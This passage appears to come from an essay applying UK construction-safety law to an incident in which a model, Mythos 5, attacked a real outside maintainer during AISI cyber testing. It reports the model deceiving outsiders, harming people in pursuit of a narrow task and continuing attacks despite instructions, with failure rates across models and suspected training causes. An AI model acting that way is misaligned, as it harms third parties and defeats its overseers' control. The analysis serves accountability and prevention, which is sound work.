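AISI had not told the models to leave real people alone, and a later experiment suggests that this mattered. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the worst run in a simulation and edited the model's notes on its own progress. When 16 edits indicated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, Mythos 5 carried on every time. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it carried on in 3 of 25 attempts. A plain instruction would therefore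 probably have prevented most of this, although an instruction in the original prompt may work differently from one in the notes. The 12 per cent failure rate shows why instructions come last in the general principles of prevention. AISI (2026) has since concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic would have owed a designer's or a manufacturer's duties for the model. Its share of the blame is more than a formality, because Mythos 5 behaved much worse than the other models under the same conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts it at 9 of the model's 43 runs, or 21 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did something similar in 1 of 35 runs, and the five remaining models in none of their 44. (The runs were not fully independent, since some later ones found and used what an earlier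 one had left online.)

Anthropic has attributed the incident partly to the model's tendency to reason its way to convenient conclusions and its willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier reports on its models, so under CDM-style rules it could say that the risk was foreseeable and that it had passed on the information. Calling the risk foreseeable would count against the company, because designers must try to eliminate foreseeable risks. The claim that it had passed on the information depends on whether a general description was enough for such an unusual risk. A warning that the model might deceive outsiders if given open internet access and a very hard task would have been far more useful to AISI.

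It is unclear whether Anthropic could reasonably have removed the fault. The company suspects that faulty training tasks contributed, and acknowledges that its reviewers sometimes dismissed automatic warnings about tasks that were defective. A court sentencing a builder would treat ignored warnings as a sign of high culpability. But nobody has shown that those tasks caused this behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also suspect that training rewarded finishing the task over reasoning honestly, but they call their evidence relatively indirect, partly because they lack details of the training. Most of the other models they tested would also attack in situations where the models said, if asked, that an attack would harm real people. If every developer has the problem, it may be harder to fix than Anthropic's mistakes suggest.

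Nobody had the principal designer's job of comparing the model's known faults with the plan for the test. A persistent model, an open connection, missing filters and a task that looked impossible were each tolerable for some purpose, but the combination was dangerous. CDM requires a principal designer only when a project has more than one contractor, and under its default rule AISI would then have had to do the comparison itself. Anthropic might count as a second contractor alongside AISI if it was running the model on its own computers throughout, but CDM's definitions were written for construction work and don't settle the point.

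Section 6 of the 1974 Act lets a buyer take over the job of fitting a guard by giving a written undertaking, which is a better rule for the missing filters. After the incidents, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to make a very similar commitment. It asked them to cut off the internet by default, state what is out of bounds, check that the task is solvable and monitor each run as it happens. If AISI had made this commitment before July, it would have taken over much of the duty to make the model safe for the test. Anthropic would still have had to do its own testing of the model and warn AISI about what it found.
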